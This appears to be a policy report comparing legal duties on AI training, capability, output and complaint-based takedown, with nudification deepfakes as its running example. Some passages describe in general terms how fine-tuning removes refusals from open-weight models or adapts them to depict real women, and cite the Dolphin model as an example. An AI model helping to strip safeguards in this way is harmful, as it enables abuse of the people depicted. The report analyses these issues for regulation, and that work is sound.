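# Should AI Safety Duties Attach to Training or to Output? The Evidence, Including Two Decades of Notice-and-Takedown

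## How a model is built, and how complaint-based removal works

AI safety duties are legal obligations on the people who build, sell or run artificial intelligence systems, meant to reduce the harm those systems do. They can govern the making of a model, which is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. They can also govern what the finished product is able to do, the text and pictures it produces, or how the company responds to complaints. Complaint-based duties have the longest record. Since 1998, American law has encouraged websites to remove material that a copyright owner reports. European law followed in 2000 with a broader rule, and researchers have spent much of the time since counting what people report and what websites take down.

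### Four places where a law can act

Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). For example, a man might upload a colleague's holiday photo and ask an image generator for the same picture without her clothes.

A law could impose a training-time duty, which would cover the data a model learns from, how the training runs, and what the developer checks along the way. The developer might have to keep all sexual images out of the data, or only the unlawful ones. The narrower rule would do little to protect the colleague, because a generator can learn what naked bodies look like from lawful pictures and take her face from the photo the user supplies.

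A capability duty concerns what the finished model or system can do, whether or not anyone has made it do so. A regulator could test the generator before launch and refuse it if it undresses people on request. The European Union's ban on "nudification" targets AI systems. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

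An output duty applies when the model is used. The company checks the man's request, or the image before he sees it, and can block either. The model is still able to make the image, but the service around it prevents him from getting it.

Under a complaint duty, no one has to remove the picture until someone reports it. The colleague has to learn that it exists, find it and write to whoever is responsible, and by then other people may have saved it.

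The distinction between capability and output depends partly on what the law measures. A company can meet a capability duty by adding a good filter if the law measures the whole service, but not if it measures the model alone. This difference matters a great deal in practice once a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, separates interventions that prevent harm, such as testing before launch, from those that respond to it, such as content takedown. Prevention is worth more where nobody can undo the harm, which is close to the colleague's situation. But it requires lawmakers to predict harms, and rules that apply early in the chain tend to be blunt because the people working there know little about eventual uses. A model's ability to draw nudes, for example, can serve art as well as abuse. Sexual images of children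 are a rare exception because they are harmful in any context. According to the primer, developers pay first for prevention and usually pass the cost to customers, while under later remedies the victim bears the loss first and then has to seek redress.

### How a developer makes a model, and who controls each step

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a law-journal article on copyright by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, describes a supply chain of eight stages from the original human works to the finished output, and stresses that different companies may control different stages.

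Building a model starts with gathering data, and the company that trains the model often doesn't do this itself. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on datasets compiled by the nonprofit LAION. LAION's best-known dataset, LAION-5B, consists of links to billions of captioned images on the web. Nobody has an efficient way to know everything a dataset that large contains. Hugging Face and other public sites stopped offering LAION-5B after researchers found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

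Pretraining comes next and is the first and longest stage of learning. For an image generator of the common "diffusion" type, a program takes each captioned picture and adds noise, a little at a time, until only static remains. The model is then trained to remove the noise, and the program scores each attempt against the original. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure static and a new caption and remove noise until a new picture appears. The developer controls the model's design, the choice of data, the training method, and any decision to halt the run and change something. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months to train on 384 specialised chips, at an estimated computing cost of $2 million to $5 million. Lee and colleagues put the general range for pretraining at six to eight figures in dollars, or more. Few organisations can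 pay that, so a regulator of pretraining has few firms to watch.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers use it to make a model better at a task or to teach it to decline certain requests. But anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it for any purpose, at far less than the cost of the original training. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 versions of image models on two public repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai, that users had adapted to depict a particular real person. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making one can take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer with a large graphics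 card. The figures come from the repositories' own descriptions and download counts, so they measure how easy these tools are to get, not how many images people made with them.

The developer then chooses how other people will reach the model. One way is a hosted service, where the parameters stay on the company's servers and users send requests over the internet. The company can add other software around the model, for example to insert hidden instructions into each request or to run an output filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. None of this changes the parameters. Whoever runs the service controls this software, and that may be a different firm from the one that trained the model. The operator can also keep a record of requests and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

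The other way is to publish the parameters, which makes the result an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without any filter, because the filter was never part of the model. If the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, the downloader can try to train the refusals away. The developer cannot recall the parameters, and releasing a safer version does not stop old copies from working. Meta at first gave its Llama language model only to people who applied for it, but a copy soon appeared on the message board 4chan. The licence for Llama 2 lists forbidden uses, but Lee and colleagues consider such terms impossible to enforce once the parameters are published.

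Once a model is published, only the person running it controls its output, and in the colleague's case that person is the wrongdoer. The developer can no longer comply with a duty on output. Duties on training and capability still have some effect, because the developer can meet them before publication, although later fine-tuning may undo part of the work. Complaints also keep a small role, because a repository such as Civitai can delete a user-uploaded model built to depict one woman, just as a video site can delete a clip. Deletion doesn't remove the copies already on people's computers.

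### Notice-and-takedown, step by step

The best-known system of removal on complaint is section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Copyright owners feared the internet would make copying effortless. Internet companies feared lawsuits over what their customers did, with reason, since a court can award up to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringes. The Congressional Research Service, in *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, calls the result a "grand bargain" between the two industries.

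Under the bargain in section 512, companies get a safe harbor, which protects them from liability as long as they meet stated conditions. It shields them from paying damages and limits the orders a court can make against them. The four safe harbors cover carrying data, caching it (keeping temporary copies), hosting users' material and linking to material elsewhere. The hosting provision matters most here. Under the U.S. Code, a host must be unaware of the infringement and of facts that make it apparent, or act quickly once it becomes aware. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also name an agent to receive complaints, and remove material when a proper complaint arrives. The statute does not require a host to monitor its service to qualify for protection.

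A notice has to contain six things:

- the signature of the copyright owner or an agent;
- the work that the sender believes somebody has copied;
- the material to remove, with enough information for the host to find it;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

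The perjury clause covers only the sender's authority to act for the owner, not the claim that the material infringes.

A host that receives a notice must remove the material "expeditiously". The statute gives no number of days, and the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Section 512 of Title 17* that the time depends on the type and size of the company. No judge reviews the claim first. The host need not decide whether the claim is right, because the law protects a good-faith removal even if the material later turns out to be lawful. If a subscriber stored the material, the host keeps that protection only if it promptly tells the subscriber and deals properly with any objection.

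To object, the user sends the host a counter-notice that identifies the removed material and swears, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. The user must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the complainant has gone to court. Even a user who is in the right therefore loses about two weeks. The user also swears to more than the complainant did and gives a home address to someone who may sue.

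Two further rules are meant to discourage abuse. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes, or that a host removed it by mistake, must pay damages and legal fees to those injured by the misrepresentation. Because the misrepresentation must be knowing, a careless complainant may not be liable. A host must also adopt, announce and reasonably implement a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", but the statute does not define "repeat infringers" or "appropriate circumstances".

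The colleague in the example probably couldn't use any of this. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that only the copyright owner or the owner's agent can send a notice, and the owner of a photo is normally the person who took it. If the man started from one of her selfies, she has at least a claim to the original picture. If a friend took the photo, she has to rely on privacy law, the website's own terms or one of the newer statutes on intimate images.

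Section 512 lets a host ignore every notice, but a host that does so gives up its protection and must defend any lawsuit without it. The Supreme Court reduced that risk on 25 March 2026, when it threw out a $1 billion verdict that music companies had won against Cox, an internet provider. Cox had kept serving customers after repeated notices about their downloads, and had lost the safe harbor because it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers. The Court held that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough for this kind of liability; the provider must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The safe harbor is only a defence and creates no liability of its own. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over what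 their users do. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now have little reason to keep following the statute. The older evidence on takedown should be read with this change in mind, because it describes companies that thought it dangerous to ignore a notice.

### How other laws treat hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 covers most other claims against American platforms, such as defamation. A platform does not count as the publisher of what somebody else posted, and it keeps its immunity even if it reads a complaint and leaves the post up. Section 230 excludes intellectual property, which is why copyright needed its own rules. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 is closer to section 512 but covers unlawful content of every kind. A host escapes liability if it does not know of the illegal material, or removes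 it quickly after finding out. The directive left the form of notice, any counter-notice and any deadline to the member states. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the basic rule and added a procedure. Hosts must offer an easy electronic way to report content, and people who report it must explain why it is illegal and give its exact location. The host must decide with care and give the affected user its reasons. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also run an internal appeal process, and must suspend users who often post plainly illegal content and people who often send plainly unfounded notices.

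### The analogy between a host and a developer

A host is liable for an upload only if it learns of it and fails to act. The law could treat AI developers the same way, so that a developer would not be liable when its model first generates a nude picture of a user's colleague, but would be if it ignored her report. If the comparison is sound, the long record of who complains, how carefully companies read complaints and what they wrongly delete is also evidence about how such a law would work for AI.

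Lee and colleagues find that none of section 512's four safe harbors is likely to fit generative AI directly in most cases, with possible exceptions such as a service that stores models its users have fine-tuned. They still expect pressure to adopt a similar arrangement, because judges, copyright owners and technology firms have had two decades to get used to section 512 as the standard for a responsible company. A court that had to create obligations for an AI service would probably borrow from it by requiring a channel for notices, blocking after notice, and cutting off repeat offenders.

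One weakness in the comparison is that a host did not write the content. The hosting safe harbor covers storage "at the direction of a user", and section 230 covers information that somebody else provided. An AI developer chose the training data, trained the model that generates the picture, and runs or published it. The user also contributes, and in the colleague's case he supplied her photo and the whole idea. Chance plays a part too, since the same request can produce a different picture each time. Responsibility for an output is therefore shared, while responsibility for an upload usually rests with the uploader. This weakens the case for leniency toward developers, as does the fact that a developer can test its model on thousands of requests before launch, whereas a host cannot know what strangers will post. The comparison fits better when a user has worked hard to get around the safeguards,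 because his role is then much closer to an uploader's.

The other weak point is that a model holds no single file to delete. A notice to a host gives the location of an existing item, which the host can compare with the original. A notice to an AI service concerns pictures that nobody has made yet, which may resemble the reported one in many different ways. The service can filter for close matches, as large social networks already do with uploads, but Lee and colleagues expect that to solve only part of the problem. It can easily delete an item from the training data, but that doesn't change a model that has already learned from the item, and it is harder to say what removal from the model would mean. A successful complaint to a website takes the picture of the colleague off a page, but after the same complaint to the developer, the generator can still make another one if somebody uploads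 a different photo of her and rewords the request slightly.

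## Where current laws place the duty

Since spring 2025, the European Union, the US Congress and Minnesota have all passed laws against AI-made intimate images, but they place the main duty at different points. The EU regulates the product, Minnesota regulates what a company lets its users make, and Congress requires websites to remove pictures after a complaint. Laws on the most powerful general-purpose models mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, while China imposes duties on both training data and answers.

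### The EU ban on systems that make intimate images

Before the ban, EU law treated nudification mainly as a content and privacy matter, and no single law prohibited it (Euronews, 2026). The Digital Services Act applies only once someone shares a picture on a platform, so in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) considered it of little use against nudification apps themselves.

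To see how politicians fared under those rules, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight had manipulated images live on a site. Others appeared in leftover search results, or on pages that put a member's portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, so the count measures exposure, not the number of images. The researchers blame rules that act after the harm and depend on victims to find and report the images. They also fault the rules for putting the strongest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material is on small, often offshore sites.

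The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the duty to the product. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general AI law of 2024, by adding two prohibited practices to Article 5, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the operative text.

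Article 5(1a) then narrows both bans. A company that puts a system on the market, which the AI Act calls a provider, breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. That catches an app that advertises undressing. For a general image generator the test has two steps:

1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
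2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct "observed or reported misuse".

A general-purpose system is unlawful only if it meets both conditions.

All four places appear in this test, but they have different roles. Training counts in the first step as evidence of what the system will do. The clause contains no separate duty on data, so a developer may still train on lawful nudes. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The law regulates the capability of the whole system, including its safeguards, so a system can be lawful if a reliable filter blocks the banned images its model could otherwise generate.

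Recital 12 also lists safeguards a provider might use. Data cleaning and refusal training happen during the model's development. Prompt guardrails, classifiers and filters work on requests and answers, and "notice and action mechanisms" start with a complaint. The provider can choose any mix that works well enough.

Unlike the copyright safe harbor, the EU ban does not let a company wait for complaints. Article 5(1a) joins prevention and correction with an "and", so on the natural reading a provider needs both preventive measures, such as a filter, and a process for acting on reports. Answering a report within the hour would not excuse a company that had no filter.

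#### What falls outside the ban

The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of sexual activity and of listed body parts, such as genitals and exposed breasts. It leaves out cartoons, people who do not exist, medical uses, and edits that do not increase exposure, such as a new background. Grok users made many pictures of women in bikinis, and Seck and Maier warned in March that the drafts would not necessarily cover these. The final recital confirms this gap by exempting partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar objection from the researcher Silvia Semenzin, who mentioned AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs.

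The rule on child abuse material has no consent exception, but where national law provides a defence, Recital 13 allows legitimate "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Without this allowance for testing, a company could commit an offence by checking whether it complied with the rule.

Private users may fall outside the ban too. It prohibits use only by a "deployer" who sets out to make the material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses AI to make a nude image of a colleague for his own amusement would therefore probably fall under criminal law instead. According to Seck and Maier, an EU directive will require every member state from 2027 to criminalise making such an image and then making it public. That offence would not cover him if he kept the image to himself.

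#### How good a safeguard has to be

The central standard is vague. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while Recital 12 accepts measures that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a filter that stops 98 of 100 attempts might satisfy the recital but not the article.

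Seck and Maier made the complaint about vagueness while the regulation was still in draft. They accepted that no safeguard stops everything and that a workable ban must tolerate some failures. But the drafts gave little detail on which measures would be enough, so each provider could interpret "effective" for itself. They wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work, and how well, in enough detail for outside experts to test the claims. The final regulation partly addresses this with a list of measures and a state-of-the-art yardstick, but it sets no maximum failure rate and no standard set of test requests. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban began, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before the final guidance is available.

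An open standard has advantages over a fixed percentage, which would soon be out of date and would let companies tune their filters to the official test. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) worried more about a rule that was too strict. They argue that providers should be liable only if their safeguards were inadequate, not whenever someone gets past them, because users constantly trade new ways around restrictions. Legislators adopted roughly that approach. But a cautious company facing a large fine and an unclear threshold has good reason to block lawful nudity as well.

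The standard is hardest to apply to open-weight models. The ban concerns AI *systems*, and under recital 97 of the original AI Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the weights can therefore argue that it has placed no system on the market. But the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases in describing which corrections are reasonable.

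Much will also depend on the meaning of "significant technical modification". Hawkins documented quick fine-tuning that adapts an image model to depict a particular woman. This takes little effort but may have a large effect, and the text does not specify whether effort or effect makes a modification significant. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would hold whoever removes the safeguards responsible for the new system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to expressly cover misuse of open-weight models.

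#### Who enforces it

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into the largest platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest, which probably includes the typical small nudification app. Soares reported that in June 2026 only eight member states had named an authority, and Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said her office could not enforce the AI Act until the country's parliament passed a national law.

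The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000. The power to remove a system from the market matters more for such firms, but it is difficult to use against an operator outside the EU. This may be why the Commission began with the companies that lead users to the apps. On the ban's first day, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

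NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban began to apply, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is far too short to judge any law, but the report does show that the date a ban begins to apply is a poor guide to the supply of these tools.

### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

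Minnesota's law, HF 1606, has fewer conditions, at least in the press accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays reports from Reuters and CBS, says the law applies to website operators, software developers and others. They may not let users generate a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

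The duty falls between capability and output. A company that runs its own image service can comply by blocking requests, without changing the model. A developer whose software runs on the customer's computer cannot block requests, so it would have to make the software incapable of producing the image, or at least hard to misuse. In both cases, the duty applies even if nobody has complained.

Minnesota legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The ban became law on 7 May 2026. xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the statute was overbroad, meaning that it also prohibited a substantial amount of lawful speech, and that it was "content-based",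 meaning that it restricted expression because of what it depicts. American courts usually uphold content-based laws only if the state has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

The courts have so far ruled only on whether the state may enforce the law while the case proceeds. On 31 July, in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused an emergency order. He reasoned in a two-page ruling that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction. The attorney general's office, which is defending the law, quotes passages from that ruling on xAI's delay and on the public interest, which he said "tips steeply in favor of the State". He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest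 in curbing these images. Neither the July order nor the quoted passages decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

On 2 October, after Minnesota's ban had been in force for two months, a federal appeals court blocked it while xAI's appeal continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence about the constitutional question, although the judges must have seen some merit in waiting.

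The EU's drafters anticipated a similar objection. In Recital 14, they concede that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but justify it as narrow, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who did not consent and requires companies with a general-purpose product to take only reasonable and adequate measures. The vagueness that Seck and Maier criticised results partly from this defence, since a stricter and clearer rule would restrict more lawful expression.

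### Removal within 48 hours under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries, but it does not regulate the AI systems that generate them. It also requires platforms to remove such images after a complaint. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has been able to enforce the requirement since 19 May 2026.

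The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular business. It does not apply to email or internet access providers. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends a written request with four elements:

- a signature, on paper or electronic;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
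- a short statement of good-faith belief that she did not consent, with any relevant information;
- contact details.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

This helps the colleague much more than copyright law does, because she doesn't need to own the photo and the platform has a deadline. Shultz et al. note that British rules now set the same 48-hour limit, while neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's data protection law sets a fixed deadline. But she still has to find the picture first, and she has to start again if the man generates a new version, because it is not an identical copy.

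The Act also protects uploaders much less than section 512 does. It has no counter-notice, so a person whose lawful picture is removed has no statutory way to get it back. The person requesting removal swears nothing under penalty of perjury, and the Act has no special penalty for a false request, although false complaints were already a problem under section 512. A platform that removes material in good faith is protected from lawsuits over the removal. One that fails to comply with a valid request commits an unfair or deceptive practice, for which the Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A platform has two days to decide, and nearly all its legal risk comes from leaving material up, so deleting a doubtful picture is the safer choice.

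There is a decent reason to leave out the counter-notice: if the copyright rule on restoring material applied to intimate images, a victim might have to sue to keep a nude picture of herself offline. Congress could have added a lighter check, such as an internal appeal that keeps the image down until someone has reviewed it, but chose not to.

The NO FAKES bill, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would combine a takedown system for unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness with liability for products designed primarily to make them.

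### China's rules on data and answers

China places duties on both training and output. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in China, not to research that a company keeps in-house. Article 7 requires lawful sources of training data, respect for intellectual property and consent for personal information. Article 4 prohibits generating unlawful content, including content that endangers the state.

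Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a complaint about output can lead a provider to retrain its model. Article 15 requires providers to have a channel for complaints. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. This addresses a weakness of takedown for AI, which is that the model can produce the same content again after one copy is removed. An earlier draft gave companies three months to retrain the model to prevent this, but the final text dropped the deadline.

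China's cybersecurity standards committee set thresholds for screening training data in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document it published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the document's approach in November 2025. A company first samples each data source and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass. An automatic check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass.

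The model's answers must also meet thresholds. The company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. This limit on over-refusal is unusual, and the EU ban does not have one.

These figures are clear, but they are a weak check on rare and serious content. If one training item in 100,000 is child abuse material, a random sample of 4,000 will contain none of it about 96% of the time. At that rate, a data set of a billion items would contain 10,000 such items and probably pass the manual check. The 90% pass mark for answers would allow 100 bad answers in a test of 1,000. The standard's 31 categories of risk also include political offences such as inciting the subversion of state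 power, so a high score partly measures effective censorship.

### General-purpose and frontier models

Western laws on the most capable models contain few numbers of this kind, apart from those that decide whom they cover. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply at training time, but they mostly require providers to keep and share records. Apart from the copyright policy, nothing in Article 53 restricts what a model learns. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk".

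The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to test them, including adversarially, to assess and reduce serious risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and attack. This is a capability duty, but the Act does not list forbidden capabilities. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Seck and Maier object that the accompanying code of practice lets each provider decide whether to assess intimate images as a risk, which was one argument for a specific ban.

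Article 50(2) of the AI Act also clearly places a duty on output. It requires providers to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Systems on the market before August 2026 had to comply by 2 December, the day the nudification ban began. A mark could help a platform recognise the colleague's picture as a fake, but it would not stop anyone from making it.

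California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a company that follows a weak framework has largely complied, because the state can punish a company more easily for breaking its framework than for the framework's weakness.

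New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further and imposed a true capability duty. It prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and left a disclosure law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

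None of these Western laws lets a government stop a training run before it starts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed such a power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan for the leading laboratories combines compulsory risk assessments and outside testing with government authority to block risky training. This would place the duty earlier than any law above. Officials would have to judge a model's dangers before it exists, using the developer's plans and tests of the model's predecessors.

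### The laws compared

Statutes are good evidence of what legislators wanted and could agree on, but poor evidence of what works. The EU ban is days old, a court has paused Minnesota's, and the vote counts reflect how much people dislike these images, not whether the rules reduce them. Lawmakers regulated products and outputs directly where the harm was specific and easy to recognise, and relied on testing and disclosure where it was broad or still hypothetical.

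| Law | State in December 2026 | Training | Capability | Output | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 ban | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Data cleaning can count as a safeguard | Main duty, on the whole system | Filters can count as a safeguard | Provider must correct reported misuse |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Apply since August 2025 | Records, data summary, copyright policy | Tests and risk reduction for the largest models | None | Reports of serious incidents |
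| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Applies to older systems since 2 December 2026 | None | None | Machine-readable marks | None |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Paused since 2 October 2026 | None | Software must not let users make the images | Hosted services can comply by blocking | None |
| Take It Down Act | Platform duty enforceable since May 2026 | None | None | None | Removal within 48 hours |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Lawful sources, sampled data | Tests of the service | Sampled answers, refusal rates | Complaint channel, removal, correction of the model |
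| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published risk framework | Published risk assessments | None | Incident reports to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | None | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Amodei's proposal | Not law | Government could block risky training | Compulsory outside tests | None | None |

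## Arguments and economic models for each placement

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' safety and be able to shut them down. Much of the current argument about where duties belong goes back to the fight over that bill. Its opponents wanted the law to govern how people use AI, while others wanted it to start with the company that builds the model. Economists had already spent years studying a similar choice, between safety rules and lawsuits.

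### Regulating uses and outputs

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the lab Answer.AI, compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). Nobody who makes such a tool can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. If the law holds the makers responsible anyway, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will dare to make one. He wanted the state to regulate risky applications instead, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a commentary on the same bill, objects that a developer could have become liable if somebody used its model to cause, say, $500 million in damage, which no developer can rule out.

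The comparison with a word processor somewhat understates AI's role in producing harmful content, because an image generator creates nearly all of a fake nude, while a word processor contributes nothing to the content of a threatening letter.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, a longer essay from June 2024, Howard distinguished releasing a model, which means giving its parameters to other people, from deploying a system that uses them. He argued that parameters do no harm until someone uses them in a system. He would regulate only deployment, including deployment inside the company that trained the model, so a lab that connected a half-trained model to outside computers would still have duties. Howard also pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers, so a law on release would fall on open-weight developers and spare the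 largest companies.

His main evidence is a model called Dolphin, whose makers fine-tuned a Chinese model, Qwen 2, for about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2 had called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang "a complete lie", while Dolphin answered that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs. The bill's sponsor had proposed to release the original developer from responsibility only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation, so Qwen's developer would have remained responsible for Dolphin. The example rests on a few questions to one pair of models, but Hawkins's findings on adapted image models are consistent with it.

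The ease of fine-tuning can also support the opposite conclusion, that a duty should fall on the developer before publication. Once a model is public, a duty on deployment falls on people such as a man who wants a nude picture of his colleague, and he is unlikely to obey it.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google proposes that rules for ordinary, widely used AI products should address "outputs, not inputs". On copyright, it wants training on public web pages to stay lawful and infringement to depend on whether a particular picture or passage copies an existing work. Google accepts filters that stop a model from reproducing its training material. It does not want filters used to judge whether output is merely "too similar" to an earlier work, and would leave such cases to notice-and-takedown.

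This arrangement suits Google, which trains models on web data and has handled takedown notices for decades. The argument for it still has some merit, because courts find similarity hard to judge and a filter that erred on the side of blocking would suppress much lawful imitation. Google's historical argument is weaker. At an intellectual property forum in August 2026, Google described traditional copyright as a system that has always focused on outputs. But American law gives authors the exclusive right to make copies, whether or not the public sees them, which is why developers who copy books into a training set need a defence such as fair use.

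A law on outputs alone also misses harm done while a company is making a model. Someone whose medical records ended up in the training data has a grievance even if the model never repeats them. *Mapping AI Policy* finds rules on data suppliers most useful in cases like this, where the data itself is the problem, although developers can evade the rules by scraping or buying data abroad.

American states have taken both approaches. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* contrasts California, which since January 2026 has required developers to disclose their sources of training data, with Colorado, which revised its AI law in May to focus on outcomes. A business in Colorado must identify where AI materially influences an important decision about someone, and notify the person if the result goes against them. Daryl Lim, a law professor interviewed by PYMNTS, is concerned that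 only a handful of firms can train frontier models because they control the computing power, the data and the distribution. A rule about outputs would not change that concentration.

### Regulating the model and its developer

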